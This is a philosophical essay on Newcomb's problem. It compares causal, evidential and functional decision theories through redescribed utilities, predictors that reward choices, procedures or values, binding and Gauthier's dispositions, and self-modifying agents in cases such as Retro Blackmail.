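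Making the boxes transparent should remove this doubt. Lowering the predictor's accuracy helps to identify an agent with a fixed bonus, whose limit stays the same. With equal weights, the limit for an agent who maximises decision-value falls from $490,000 at 99% accuracy to $200,000 at 70%.

The value of a symbolic bonus might depend on the predictor's accuracy. Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind to show she is trustworthy may see no point in doing so if the predictor is tossing a coin. She will then take both boxes at *p* = 0.5, as the EDT agent does. To tell the two apart, we would have to try several levels of accuracy. The most the EDT agent would leave behind falls steadily, from $800,000 at 90% accuracy to $600,000 at 80% and $400,000 at 70%. There is no obvious reason why the value of a gesture should fall at the same rate.

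### Can redescription explain any choice?

Someone determined to explain the EDT agent's choices by her values could still do so. An agent who follows CDT would make the same choices in every column of the table if she had a bonus that was always worth 1,000,000(2*p* − 1) dollars and that vanished when she could see into the large box. Schwarz points out in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that we can make any behaviour fit expected utility theory, because we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. The objection is that we can't use a theory that fits any behaviour to show that someone has chosen badly.

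The same worry arises outside Newcomb's problem, because philosophers regularly use redescription to answer supposed counterexamples to expected utility theory. In one such example, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest prefers the second-largest slice of cake. She will take a particular slice if there is a larger one on the plate, but not if it is the largest. Her preferences look inconsistent if we describe the outcomes only as slices of cake, but they look sensible once we distinguish taking a slice from taking the largest slice. Baccelli and Mongin, in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?*, examine Sen's cases and two well-known paradoxes about risk and uncertainty, and conclude that redescription offers "no easy way out".

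Schwarz quotes John Broome's 1991 proposal that we should treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness passes this test. Being a one-boxer might too, if the player has a good account of what one-boxing means to her. But it is hard to see how her preferences could rationally include a bonus that equals 1,000,000(2*p* − 1) and disappears when someone removes the lid of a box. If they can't, Broome's principle would stop us from using this bonus to disguise EDT as CDT.

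The principle works only if rationality rules out some preferences. Nesov and Davis largely deny that it does, and anyone who agrees with them has to allow the peculiar bonus.

Schwarz rejects Broome's limit for another reason. Suppose rationality requires us to be indifferent between two outcomes, but someone prefers one of them and pays to get it. Under Broome's principle, her utility function must give both outcomes the same value, so she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks this describes her poorly, because she is doing exactly what she ought to do given her desire, and the desire itself is irrational. In the same way, Schwarz would fault the values of a one-boxer with an indefensible bonus, not her decision rule. If we follow Broome, the bonus isn't part of her utility function, so she must be failing to follow CDT.

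Schwarz seems right that to explain why someone acted, we should count everything she cares about, sensible or not. But his view gives us no reason to believe she has a particular desire just because it would explain her choice. In the case of the polite guest, we have plenty of other evidence for the desire, since she also holds doors open and apologises when she is late. If the only evidence for a desire is the choice we want to explain, we could explain that choice just as well by saying that the agent follows a different decision rule.

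Redescription may have a limit even without Broome's principle. In another post, Schwarz considers an agent whose only basic desire is *not* to maximise expected utility, and who knows this about herself. He argues that all her options must then have the same expected utility, so she maximises expected utility whatever she does and can never get what she wants.

### If choices define utilities

All of this assumes the mentalist view of utility. The behaviourist alternative is common in economics, where it is usually called revealed preference. On this view, as Schwarz describes it in *Objects of revealed preference*, an agent prefers X to Y if she is disposed to choose X when she could have had Y. If her dispositions meet certain formal conditions, we can assign numbers to the options so that she always prefers the one with the higher number. These numbers *are* her utility function, so if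 her dispositions to choose change, her utilities may have changed by definition.

The commenter who explained the hitchhiker's choice by his dislike of breaking promises held a version of this view, and thought that standard experiments could measure all of our moral motives as preferences. Later, someone defined utility as whatever a person's decisions maximise, and another commenter replied that naming something doesn't guarantee that it exists. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms, but they didn't prove that anyone's preferences satisfy them.

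A single choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't determine the player's utilities. If we assume that she follows CDT, her one-boxing shows that she values taking only one box, apart from the money, at more than $1,000, but if we assume that she follows EDT, it may show only that she likes money. A strict behaviourist regards these as two descriptions of the same facts, so on this view no fact settles whether a player has changed her decision rule or her values. If we describe players using CDT, one who takes both boxes on Monday and one box on Tuesday, in otherwise identical problems, has changed her utility function. A rule against changing one's utility function would then forbid her from ever changing her mind about Newcomb's problem.

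A less strict version of the view avoids this result. Nozick suggested measuring utilities in situations where acts have no evidential or symbolic significance, then using the same utilities in situations where they do. Simple choices between sums of money would show how much the player values money. If she attaches a fixed bonus to one-boxing, we can measure it using the 50% accurate predictor. One-boxing is then no evidence that the box is full, so the largest sum she would leave behind shows how much she values one-boxing itself.

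Finding a neutral situation can be difficult, since people may care about the gamble used to measure their other desires. F. P. Ramsey addressed this by using "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to the agent. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (Cooper 2008) explores the connection with Nozick's account. Nozick's method also requires the player's values to stay the same from one situation to the next. Her choices alone can't establish this, because a bonus that changes with the predictor's accuracy would fit them equally well.

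A strict behaviourist can avoid these difficulties but still faces the original puzzle. A typical two-boxer offered a straight choice between $1,000 and $1,000,000 will take the million. Yet with a 99% accurate predictor, her disposition to take both boxes will earn her far less on average than a disposition to take one would. These are facts about choices and money, and they hold whether we say that the one-boxer has different values, a different decision rule, or neither.

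## Whether the predictor rewards choices, procedures or values

The predictor in Newcomb's problem puts the million in the opaque box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever her reason. She might follow EDT, follow CDT with a $5,000 fondness for one-boxing, or think that transparent boxes bring bad luck. She might even be a CDT agent who wants to leave with as few dollars as possible. Taking only the opaque box gets that agent $1,000 less than taking both, regardless of what the opaque box contains, so she one-boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, she leaves with an average of $990,000, while a CDT agent who loves money leaves with an average of $11,000.

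Other predictors might pay only players who reason in a certain way or have certain values, in which case making the right choice wouldn't be enough. Whether an agent could gain by changing its values, and not just its decision rule, depends on what the predictor responds to.

### What a payoff can depend on

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) classifies decision problems by their mechanism, the steps that determine what each agent receives. In an action-determined problem, these steps depend on nothing about the agent except actions it has already taken. In a decision-determined problem, they may also depend on what the agent *will* choose, as long as it does face that choice at some point. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the only thing about the player that affects the prediction is her coming choice. The predictor can make mistakes, provided they don't depend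 on anything else about her either.

In Nozick's original version, the reward depends partly on how the player chooses, as well as on what they choose. He says in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to decide by flipping a coin. Someone who one-boxes because of a coin flip therefore does worse than someone who one-boxes after thinking about it. Yudkowsky drops this rule, as most later writers do.

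A record of past outcomes may not show how a problem works. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, nearly everyone chooses vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who choose vaccine B are ill for a month. Some people have a genotype with which vaccine B would make them ill for only a day, but by coincidence none of them has ever tried it, so the choice of vaccine alone seems to determine how long the illness lasts. People with this genotype would be foolish to keep choosing A if they knew how B would affect them.

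The table adds problems in which the payoff depends on how or why an agent chooses.

| What the payoff depends on | Example | Can an agent who wants only money win? |
|---|---|---|
| The act | A button that pays $10,000 | Yes, with CDT, EDT or FDT |
| The choice the agent would make | Newcomb's problem | Yes, with EDT or FDT |
| The procedure behind the choice | A million for choosing alphabetically | Only by choosing alphabetically |
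| The values behind the choice | A million for not caring about money | No |

CDT does as well as any rule can on action-determined problems. For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria. She works out what people who make each choice can expect to receive, then makes the choice that does best by her own utility function. If she knows how the problem works, no other agent can systematically do better. Yudkowsky defines her to have this property and doesn't claim, at that point, that it makes her rational.

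In a decision-determined problem, new values can bring an agent more money only by changing what it will choose. Gloria can make the same choice with her old values, so changing one's values is never the only way to win such a problem, although some agents might find it easier than changing their decision rule.

### Paying for a procedure

In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box dilemma, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose the box that comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. Taking box A to save her doesn't work, since you would then be choosing it for its consequences. A human parent might well be unable to save her, but an artificial agent that could rewrite its own code might do so by adding an exception to its decision rule, so that it chose alphabetically, without working out the consequences,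 between 7 and 8 a.m. on one particular day.

The AlphaBeta problem is a milder version that is closer to Newcomb's. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box A only if it expects the player to choose alphabetically for its own sake. EDT agents, FDT agents and Gloria all fail to get the million because, if they took box A, they would do so for the money. Someone who always picks the alphabetically first option, without thinking about money, gets the million.

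Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational, since it does well only on problems designed to favour it. If the payoff depended only on the choice, an agent that maximises expected utility could also take box A, after working out that it was best.

This sort of predictor gives an agent no reason to change its values. A parent who rewrites her decision rule still wants her daughter to live. The new rule serves that wish better than the old one, even though for an hour it must ignore what she wants.

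### Paying for values

*Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a problem in which the payoff depends on your values. Your mother, who can tell if you are lying, offers to pay for your lunch if you make yourself so repelled by eating animals that you become a vegetarian. You compare the two futures and turn her down, because by your present values the meat is worth more than the lunch money.

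Suppose an infallible predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for players who don't care about money. A player who wants only money will find the box empty whatever decision rule she follows, because the predictor ignores her choice. She gets at most $1,000 whether she uses CDT, EDT, FDT, alphabetical order or Gloria's method.

If the agent could stop caring about money before the predictor examined her, the predictor would fill the box. She might then leave the $1,000,000 behind, so she would also need some other reason to take it, such as a liking for boxes. If she took both boxes, the change in her values would have made her $1,000,000 better off by her original standard.

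A predictor that pays for values considers much more than what the player will do with the boxes. This is true even for a strict behaviourist, who might object that paying for values is just paying for choices. On the behaviourist's view, values also depend on choices in situations the agent never meets, and those choices cannot affect the payoff in a decision-determined problem.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

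Two-boxers leave with less money, so one-boxers ask them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million because, when they chose, "there were no millions to be had".

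Lewis tests whether one-boxers have to accept this answer by trying to construct a case that rewards choices EDT counts as irrational. A predictor announces that it will leave a million only for players it expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. Suppose that choice is one-boxing. The player should then expect a million if she one-boxes and only the visible $1,000 if she takes both, which makes one-boxing rational under EDT. If the irrational choice is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the choices aren't tied.

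Such a predictor is therefore impossible. Under EDT, nobody can expect to get rich by choosing irrationally, although it might happen unexpectedly. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, concludes that the argument is a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently say that their smaller winnings prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

A predictor could still penalise people for *following* EDT, or any other theory. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor checks at 7 a.m. whether a player called Quenya follows some theory Q, and leaves the opaque box empty if she does. Her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so she and everyone else should take both boxes, and we can't judge Q by how little she wins.

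Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, rewards predicted one-boxing, which is different from rewarding irrationality even if one-boxing is irrational. For example, Lewis should count the CDT agent with a $5,000 bonus as choosing rationally, and the predictor pays her anyway. The riches go to irrational players only if we assume they want nothing but money.

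A causal decision theorist might say it is unfair to pay people for predicted choices, because the purpose of deciding is to bring about effects. To them, a predictor that responds to a decision in advance seems as arbitrary as one that pays people to believe the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose rescuing a hitchhiker costs a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and some hitchhikers will pay $100 afterwards. The driver tries to work out who will pay because he wants the $100, not because he wants to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky admits that real drivers respond to other things too, since some people blush more easily than others and some are wrong about how trustworthy they are.

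### Rachel's defence

In his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce has a character called Rachel defend two-boxing. In his version, a psychologist offers people $1,000, and has already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and is rich. Rachel accepts, and explains that the psychologist knew what type of person she was, so $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get. She admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses. But Joyce says that when she wishes she were that type, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

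In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to work out what a fair comparison would be, using a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. With a 90% accurate predictor, the opaque box is full in 90% of Erica's games and 10% of Chloe's. The table gives the average winnings for each choice in each set of games.

| | Chloe's games (box full 10% of the time) | Erica's games (box full 90% of the time) |
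|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 |

Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks the comparison should give them the same opportunities, so she compares the two choices within each column of the payoff table. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in both columns.

By Chloe's standard, both choices are irrational in another game, where a predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open and is right 80% of the time. Whichever door the player opens, she earns $20 on average, while the other door would have earned her $80. Chloe revises her standard, and Gallow eventually has her conclude that what matters is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, rather than how much she ends up with. This still connects rationality to riches, but less obviously than Erica's view does.

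### Envying genes, choices and values

Yudkowsky has a different objection to Rachel. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he makes it part of his definition of rationality that "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices". Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist paid people for their genes. But all she wants is to be someone who refuses the money, no matter how or why, and if she envies that act, Yudkowsky thinks she should just refuse the money herself.

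Genes are different, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. In a study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew, and gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. A gum-chewer with the gene may envy people who avoid gum, but what she envies is their genes, and copying their choice would only make her more likely to die.

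Rachel would say that copying Irene wouldn't help her, since refusing can't change what is already in her account. Yudkowsky recognises that a CDT agent has to think of its own type as a fact about its background. But anyone who refuses the money is the refusing type, whereas a gum-chewer who gives up gum still has the gene.

Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, denies that Rachel envies Irene's choice. Rachel would like to have Irene's disposition, so that the psychologist deposits the million, and then surprise him by taking the $1,000 as well. This is a coherent wish, but if the psychologist is accurate, Rachel is wishing to be one of the few people he gets wrong, which she can't plan on.

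In Newcomb's problem, envying someone's values amounts to envying her choice. Suppose a greedy two-boxer envies the agent with the $5,000 bonus. The bonus brought that agent a million dollars only because it led her to one-box, and an agent with a different decision rule could one-box without the bonus.

The case is different if the predictor gives the million only to people who don't care about money. A greedy player and an indifferent one might both take both boxes, and the greedy one would leave with $1,000 while the indifferent one left with $1,001,000. The indifferent player did nothing that the greedy player could copy to get the million. The greedy player envies the other's values as she might envy a gene, and being poorer doesn't suggest that she chose badly.

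But people may be able to change their values more easily than their genes. Suppose that the day before, someone had told both players what the predictor would do and offered them a pill that removes all interest in money, and only one of them had taken it. The other would now envy a choice that she could have made herself, so by the envy principle, she should have taken the pill.

This need not conflict with Yudkowsky's use, in the same essay, of the saying "the utility function is not up for grabs". He is criticizing someone who decides to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that Newcomb's problem stops making her decision rule look bad. A player who takes the pill to get more dollars has a different motive, even if she won't care about dollars afterwards.

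Some people might feel no envy. Yudkowsky mentions that Isaac Asimov said he would take only the box containing $1,000. An agent who valued CDT's way of thinking above any sum of money could also see Irene's million without regret. Yudkowsky calls such an agent consistent only in a trivial sense, because it attaches an immense utility to using one decision rule. That seems fair, but the agent still kept what it valued more than the million. The envy principle counts against Rachel because she does want the money.

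### Whether a good disposition makes the act rational

Even if Rachel should have wanted to be the refusing type, it may not follow that refusing is rational. Chappell illustrates this with a story adapted from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, but later takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see the change and leaves him alone. Then Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and they both die. Acquiring the disposition to ignore threats was a good idea, but acting on it seems disastrously foolish.

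One commenter replied that such examples reward or punish a way of thinking, and that no decision theory should have to do well on them. This is a good answer to another of Chappell's cases, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. It is less convincing in Joe's case, since Tom normally leaves him alone because of what Joe would *do* if threatened.

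A better answer is that the disposition was a gamble. Suppose Tom would otherwise threaten Joe every day, and Joe thinks dying is a million times worse than shining a pair of shoes. Ignoring threats is the better policy if the chance of a glitch on any given day is less than one in a million. Gloria would choose that policy and stick to it, even with the bomb in front of her. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably feel the same way about leaving $1,000 in a transparent box, where the loss is money rather than a life.

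### Judging decision theories by their success

Greene argues that we should judge decision theories by how well their users do, much as a pharmaceutical scientist judges treatments by their effects on patients. The comparison is a thought experiment, and its result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and keeps the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer than they would by taking one. If she varies the decision theory before the predictor makes its forecast, the prediction varies too, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get a million dollars. Greene thinks the real disagreement about Newcomb's problem is over which of these to vary.

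To keep the experiments fair, Greene gives the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. An agent's theory may also affect its payoffs only through what the agent chooses. If someone poisons every patient who takes a flu treatment, the treatment will do worse than a placebo, but this doesn't show that it fails to treat flu. Under this condition, neither the AlphaBeta problem nor the predictor that hates theory Q counts against any decision theory.

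EDT has problems too. Gibbard and Harper described an experiment in which a million people open the opaque box first and then decide whether to take the visible $1,000. Only 10,000 find a million dollars, and all but 100 of these leave the $1,000 behind, saying that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it. Gibbard and Harper thought this was plainly irrational, and concluded that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument must be flawed because it would favour these people. Greene instead concludes that EDT agents' success in the ordinary problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because they get rich when the box is closed but not when it is open.

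Greene varies theories and not acts mainly because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap if everyone had the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. Causal decision theorists can reply that it is odd but true, and Greene thinks they should say so instead of blaming the predictor. The experiments can't settle this, because both sets of results are correct.

If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, no decision theory she adopts could affect it. Greene says that an experiment on this case would test whatever process produced the player, not her decision theory. But the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy might be the same as before, and an FDT agent would still take one box. It isn't obvious that making the forecast before her birth should matter so much.

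In these experiments, the agents' goals stay fixed. Suppose we instead give everyone CDT and vary what they want. Agents with the $5,000 bonus for one-boxing then win far more dollars than agents who want only money. But Greene notes that theorists often measure an agent's success by its own preferences, and these agents have different preferences. The agents with the bonus would count it on top of their winnings. Agents who hate money would win just as many dollars and consider that a very bad outcome. We can't say which values did best until we choose whose values to judge by.

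## Changing the decision procedure while keeping the utility function

An agent that changes only its decision rule keeps its old values, so we can judge the change by those values without having to choose between two standards. A CDT agent who wants only money, and who hears about Newcomb's problem a week in advance, has a good reason to make such a change. Suppose she can pay *c* dollars to guarantee that she will take only the opaque box. If she does this before the predictor studies her, her commitment helps to cause the prediction, so CDT counts the million among its effects. With a 99% accurate predictor, her options are worth:

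- Committing to one-boxing: 990,000 − *c*
- Not committing, and later taking both boxes: 11,000

She should commit as long as it costs less than $979,000. Even with a 75% accurate predictor, she should pay up to $499,000.

After the predictor has left, a commitment can't affect what is in the opaque box. It would only cost her *c* and the visible $1,000, so she should turn it down even if *c* is zero. The deadline for committing depends on when the predictor gets its information, which could be very early. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if the predictor relies on the player's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any standpoint after she is born.

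A common defence of two-boxing compares it to smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but, as with Yudkowsky's gum-chewers, a lesion causes both the habit and a fatal illness. Causal decision theorists say that giving up the $1,000 doesn't fill the box, just as giving up smoking doesn't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a CDT agent would take an early chance to commit to one-boxing but refuse an equally early chance to commit to not smoking. So even CDT treats the two cases differently, because an early commitment can influence the predictor but not the lesion. A causal decision theorist can accept this but reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has left.

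### Binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) call the strictest kind of commitment "binding" in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. An agent who binds herself fixes a future act, so that it no longer depends on what she will judge best at the time. Schwarz compares her future self to an automaton, because she carries out her plan without deciding anything when the boxes arrive. He can therefore say that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, even though nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box. The agent's rational decision was her earlier decision to bind herself.

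Arntzenius and colleagues studied puzzles about infinitely many decisions, a little like the version of the Lifespan Dilemma in which Omega never runs out of offers. In these puzzles, standard decision theory can lead an agent to make a disastrous series of choices. They defended the theory by arguing that this happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests that we should reject it.

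The defence would partly excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent who can bind herself will get the million if she has enough warning. But this ability doesn't help a CDT agent who first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of her, because by then she doesn't want to bind herself.

She could instead bind herself now to one-box in any Newcomb problem she might face, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends. Schwarz objects that she might face a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but with a 99% accurate demon, committed one-boxers average $11,000 and two-boxers $991,000. Binding herself to one-box therefore gains her an average of $979,000 in the original problem but loses her $980,000 in the revenge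 problem, so it pays only if she is more likely to face the original.

One commenter thought this was obviously the case, because people often decide how much to trust us by judging our character, while demons who reward untrustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replied that such everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison, and that real people also care about integrity and each other. The commenter seems right about which predictors are more common, but if Schwarz is right about what people care about, most people don't need to bind themselves to be trustworthy.

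### Gauthier's dispositions

An agent who binds herself gets the million, but binding does not make what she later does rational. The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that the act could be rational too. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) examines his argument using a case from Gregory Kavka. A nuclear power wants only to minimise harm to everyone. Its enemy will probably attack unless the nuclear power sincerely intends to retaliate, but if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating will only kill more people.

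Gauthier thought that a rational agent adopts whichever disposition best serves her aims and then acts on it. Intending to retaliate serves the nuclear power's aims best because it will probably prevent the attack. The intention is therefore rational, and this makes retaliating rational too, although it does nothing but harm. Similarly, a player who adopts a disposition to one-box before the prediction acts rationally when she later leaves the $1,000 behind. Unlike the bound agent, she is supposed to be choosing freely.

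Mark Vorobej objected that the best disposition changes after the attack. A disposition to retaliate can prevent a war before the attack, but afterwards it can only make the war worse. If rational acts are those that express the best disposition, retaliating after the attack is irrational. Similarly, once the predictor has left, a disposition to two-box is worth $1,000 more than a disposition to one-box.

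Gauthier would answer that his agent doesn't keep recalculating. She knew when she adopted the disposition that it might fail, and she is the kind of agent who stands by such decisions. MacIntosh replies that the best kind of agent to be changes too, because after the attack it is better to be someone who reconsiders a disposition that has become pointless.

MacIntosh also considers treating dispositions as mechanisms, like a switch that launches missiles automatically. Installing one could be rational even if what it does later isn't. This avoids Vorobej's objection, but it turns Gauthier's proposal into a form of binding, and the agent no longer freely chooses the later act. MacIntosh concludes that the proposal fails by its own standards, and thinks the agent's preferences should change instead.

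Vorobej and Gauthier disagree about when to judge a disposition. Vorobej judges it by what it can still achieve, and Gauthier by what it could be expected to achieve when the agent adopted it. To defend his view, Gauthier has to explain why the earlier time should matter more. The agent would have done badly without the disposition, which explains why she adopted it but not why she should still act on it. According to *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Parfit directed his counterarguments, such as the story of Tom and Joe, at Gauthier. Gauthier later revised his account, in places significantly, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

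### The rule a CDT agent would choose for itself

A third option is to rewrite the decision rule. When the boxes arrive, the agent still deliberates and still wants money, but one-boxing is rational under its new rule. According to CDT, rewriting the rule was rational, but one-boxing is still a mistake.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent with this ability wouldn't turn itself into an FDT agent. They consider a self-modifying agent about to play a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. But if the agent doesn't consider the change until just after the copying, it won't make it, because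 each copy now regards the other's choice as independent of its own. Both copies therefore defect.

The agent's utility function is the same before and after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would follow from each act. A CDT agent's target changes over time even though its preferences don't, because at each moment the agent takes everything that has already happened as given. It has a reason to prevent this change, just as it has a reason to prevent its preferences from changing. At any time *t*, it would choose a rule of always doing what would have been best from its causal standpoint at *t*.

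In Newcomb's problem, an agent with this rule takes one box only if its state after the change causes the prediction. If it rewrites its rule on Tuesday and faces the boxes on Friday, its state after Tuesday's rewrite must cause the prediction for it to take one box.

| What the predictor relies on | CDT, unchanged | CDT, rewritten on Tuesday | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An examination on Wednesday | both | one | one |
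| An examination on Wednesday, with two transparent boxes that are both full | both | one | one |
| An examination on Monday | both | both | one |
| A copy of the agent's code from Monday, which the predictor studies on Wednesday | both | both | one |

The rewritten agent acts like an FDT agent in the first two rows. But in the last row, it takes both boxes, even though the predictor hadn't yet made its prediction when the agent changed. It does so because it can no longer influence Monday's code.

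### Retro Blackmail

The last two rows may matter mainly when someone has access to an agent's past, as in a case Soares and Fallenstein describe. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market, and an honest researcher has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus.

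It would help to be an agent that refuses to pay. But a CDT agent thinks that the researcher will base his decision on what its original code would do, and that nothing it does now can change that. If the original code would pay, the researcher will release the virus whether or not the agent rewrites itself, and it will then be cheaper to pay than to refuse. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher predicts this from the code, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

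The agent would even pay to avoid a patch that makes it refuse. Let *r* be its probability that the researcher will release the virus. The agent expects to lose 100*r* million dollars if it can pay and 150*r* million if it is going to refuse, so by CDT's standards the patch costs it 50*r* million. If the agent is certain that the virus is coming, it should pay up to $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein give $49 million as an example.

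An FDT agent accepts the patch. The researcher's copy of the agent's code will make the same decision about the patch as the agent does. If that decision is to accept, the researcher will foresee a refusal and won't release the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a version of CDT that chooses in advance how to respond to everything it might observe, then sticks to that policy. This version refuses ordinary blackmail, where its policy can influence the blackmailer's prediction. It still pays in Retro Blackmail, because its policy has no causal influence on the original code. To refuse, it would also have to treat the copy's output as depending on the same calculation as its own. An agent that starts with CDT never sees a reason to make that change, even if it can do so before the researcher steals anything. The original programmers can avoid the problem because their code affects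 both the agent and the copy.

A causal decision theorist might say that this agent is right not to patch itself, because the researcher already had its code. But it is harder to argue that CDT agents can safely be left to fix their own weaknesses. This agent makes every change that is worth making by its own standards, and it still loses $100 million that an FDT agent with the same values would keep.

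### Whether a decision theory should endorse its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test whenever a new Newcomb problem lies ahead, because it advises the agent to stop using CDT for that problem. EDT also fails. If an EDT agent learned before the prediction that it would face the transparent boxes, it would commit to leaving the $1,000 behind even if both boxes were full, but without a commitment it would take both. FDT agents do what they would have committed to doing, without having to know about the problem in advance or pay *c*.

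According to MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier proposed a related test, on which the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. For followers of Hume, that aim is to satisfy one's desires. A theory could pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a bad theory might recommend itself, and a good one might recommend that people who are poor at arithmetic follow a simpler rule.

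No decision theory recommends its own use in every situation. If someone offered an FDT agent a million dollars to become an EDT agent, and it expected no Newcomb-like problems afterwards, it should probably accept. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems, and they haven't found a precise definition of fairness. Since it isn't always a fault in a theory to recommend switching to another, they need a further reason to count it as a fault in Newcomb's problem. They say their argument has force because FDT agents end up with more utility.

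Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT gives different advice at different times and, as Yudkowsky and Soares report, hold that this inconsistency is rational. Binding oneself brings about a million dollars, whereas the separate act of taking one box only loses $1,000. So an agent can have an excellent reason to bind herself and still have no reason to one-box if she forgot to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a procedure rational only if our best theory endorses it. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "rational", but the two sides also give an unbound player different advice.

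In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Schwarz argues that a series of rational choices need not add up to the best plan. He discusses Newcomb Insurance, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to one-box. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

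At the betting stage, you should bet that the prediction was right, since it almost certainly was. Knowing this, you can rationally take one box under CDT if you expect that the predictor foresaw it. You then get $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing and lose $75 if it didn't. Although you chose sensibly at each step, you would have been $50 better off either way if you had taken both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, getting $175 in the first case and losing only $25 in the second.

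Schwarz doesn't think this shows any mistake. In his view, an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would also have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone.

Schwarz's example supports his general point, but it is less helpful as a defence of CDT against the million-dollar losses in Newcomb's problem. The supposedly better plan nearly always loses $25, because the predictor anticipates it, while the plan Schwarz recommends nearly always wins $125. CDT ranks the losing plan higher only when it compares plans after the prediction. An agent who could settle on a plan before the prediction would choose to one-box and bet that the prediction was right. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people who follow CDT's recommendation to two-box end up poor.

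### Players who might be simulations

A CDT agent might one-box without changing its decision rule if it were unsure whether it was the real player or a simulation. Cooper and colleagues start from this idea. The predictor may work by simulating the player, and a good simulation would also think that it was the real player. If the player is in the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more. If she is the real player, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average. She should one-box as long as she thinks the chance that she is in the simulation is more than about 0.1%.

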